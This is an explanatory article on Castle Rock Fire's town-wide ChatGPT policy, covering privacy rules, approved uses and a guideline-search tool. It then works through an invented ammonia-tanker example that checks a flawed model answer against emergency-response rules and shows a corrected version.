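The town of Castle Rock, Colorado, drafted an AI policy without waiting for a national standard. According to *How Castle Rock Fire built an AI policy*, by Bersagel-Briese, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, members had started using chatbots on their own, and the department had no rules for this. It became concerned when it learned that some members might be using them to write the narratives in fire and medical reports. The department and the town's IT staff then helped draft a policy for every town department, with room for each to add its own needs.

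The town chose ChatGPT and requires a paid business subscription, because OpenAI does not train future models on what business subscribers enter. Nobody may enter health information or anything that identifies a person. The ban on identifying information was hard to define, because an address, a call type and an outcome may each be harmless alone but can identify a patient when combined. The department had to decide which of these details members could enter.

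Firefighters can write incident and patient reports with the AI writing tools built into the department's records system, but not with outside chatbots. The policy automatically allows AI features in other software the town has already approved. It describes other acceptable uses only in general terms, because its drafters thought they could never list them all. These uses include grant applications, personnel evaluations, project management, data analysis and everyday messages.

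The department has also connected the chatbot to a shared folder of its operating guidelines, directives and memos, so members can search them by asking questions. The user is responsible for the result and must review it thoroughly, including checking that its sources are valid.

These rules are sensible for office work, but Bersagel-Briese does not describe any rule for advice at the scene, and the search tool makes such use easy. A firefighter on the way to an ammonia leak could ask it for the department's guideline and receive a summary that omits the ban on spraying water at the source. The only protection in the published account is the user's own review, which a firefighter has the least time to do during an emergency. The department could add a line to the policy requiring the tool to display the guideline itself when the question is about an active incident.

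The privacy rule could also lead firefighters to leave out details that affect the answer. Whether to evacuate an assisted living centre depends on where it is, but a firefighter who is unsure whether an address counts as identifying information may omit it. The department could settle this in advance by allowing locations in questions about hazards, but not names or medical details.

### Checking one sentence about an ammonia leak

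In this invented example, a crew is at a leaking highway tanker at night in a light wind, and a model gives the answer "Ammonia leak: keep everyone back 60 metres and wear SCBA until the smell fades." The table shows how well the answer meets the checks that these rules and proposals imply.

| Check | Result | Status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Substance confirmed | Passes: the placard has UN1005 and the shipping paper agrees | Legally required, as far as possible |
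| Breathing protection | Fails: only air monitoring can justify removing SCBA | Legally required |
| Source and edition shown | Fails: the answer cites nothing | Proposal |
| Number matched to the source | Fails: 60 metres is for a farm nurse tank, and a highway tanker needs 150 | Proposal |
| Limits stated | Fails: the container, wind, time of day and downwind distance are missing | Proposal |
| Named person approves | The commander rejects the answer | The law makes the commander responsible; signing off each answer is a proposal |
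| Record kept | The crew saves the answer and the reason for rejecting it | The law requires a procedure for reviewing the response; saving the answer is a proposal |

The advice about the smell is the worst part, although it sounds practical. People get used to the smell of ammonia and can stop noticing it while the gas is still there. A check that compared only the distance with the Guidebook would have corrected 60 to 150 but left this instruction in place.

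Looking up the correct row to match the number is most of the work the model was supposed to save the crew. It makes more sense for a program to do the matching and for the crew to confirm the container.

A correct citation can still mislead, so a reviewer has to know which parts of an official source are still in force. If the model added that the legal exposure limit for ammonia is 35 ppm over 15 minutes, it could cite the Code of Federal Regulations, because an appendix to this same OSHA rule, on leak-testing protective suits, gives that as the established limit. But OSHA's own table of limits has 50 ppm averaged over eight hours. A court struck down the newer limits, including the 35 ppm one, in 1992, and nobody updated the appendix.

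An answer that passed would be longer:

"For a large spill of anhydrous ammonia (UN1005) from a highway tanker at night in light wind, isolate 150 metres in every direction and evacuate or shelter people up to 1.8 kilometres downwind. If the tank loses its whole load at once, double both distances. Wear SCBA until the incident commander approves less protection after air monitoring. Source: 2024 Guidebook, Guide 125 and Table 3."

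A department can make the proposed checks more binding by writing them into its emergency response plan. OSHA tells inspectors to cite an employer separately for failing to follow its plan and for responding inappropriately. A chief should therefore include only checks that crews can carry out even on a night call. If the plan required a signature for every answer from the model, the department would soon violate it.

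The department should keep the model's saved answer separate from the incident report. Varone argues in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* that a report must reflect the firsthand knowledge of the responder who signs it, and a model's text is not firsthand knowledge. The department can use the saved answer in the post-incident review. If the reviewers see that the model used the nurse-tank row for a highway tanker, they can report the fault and add the question to the next test.
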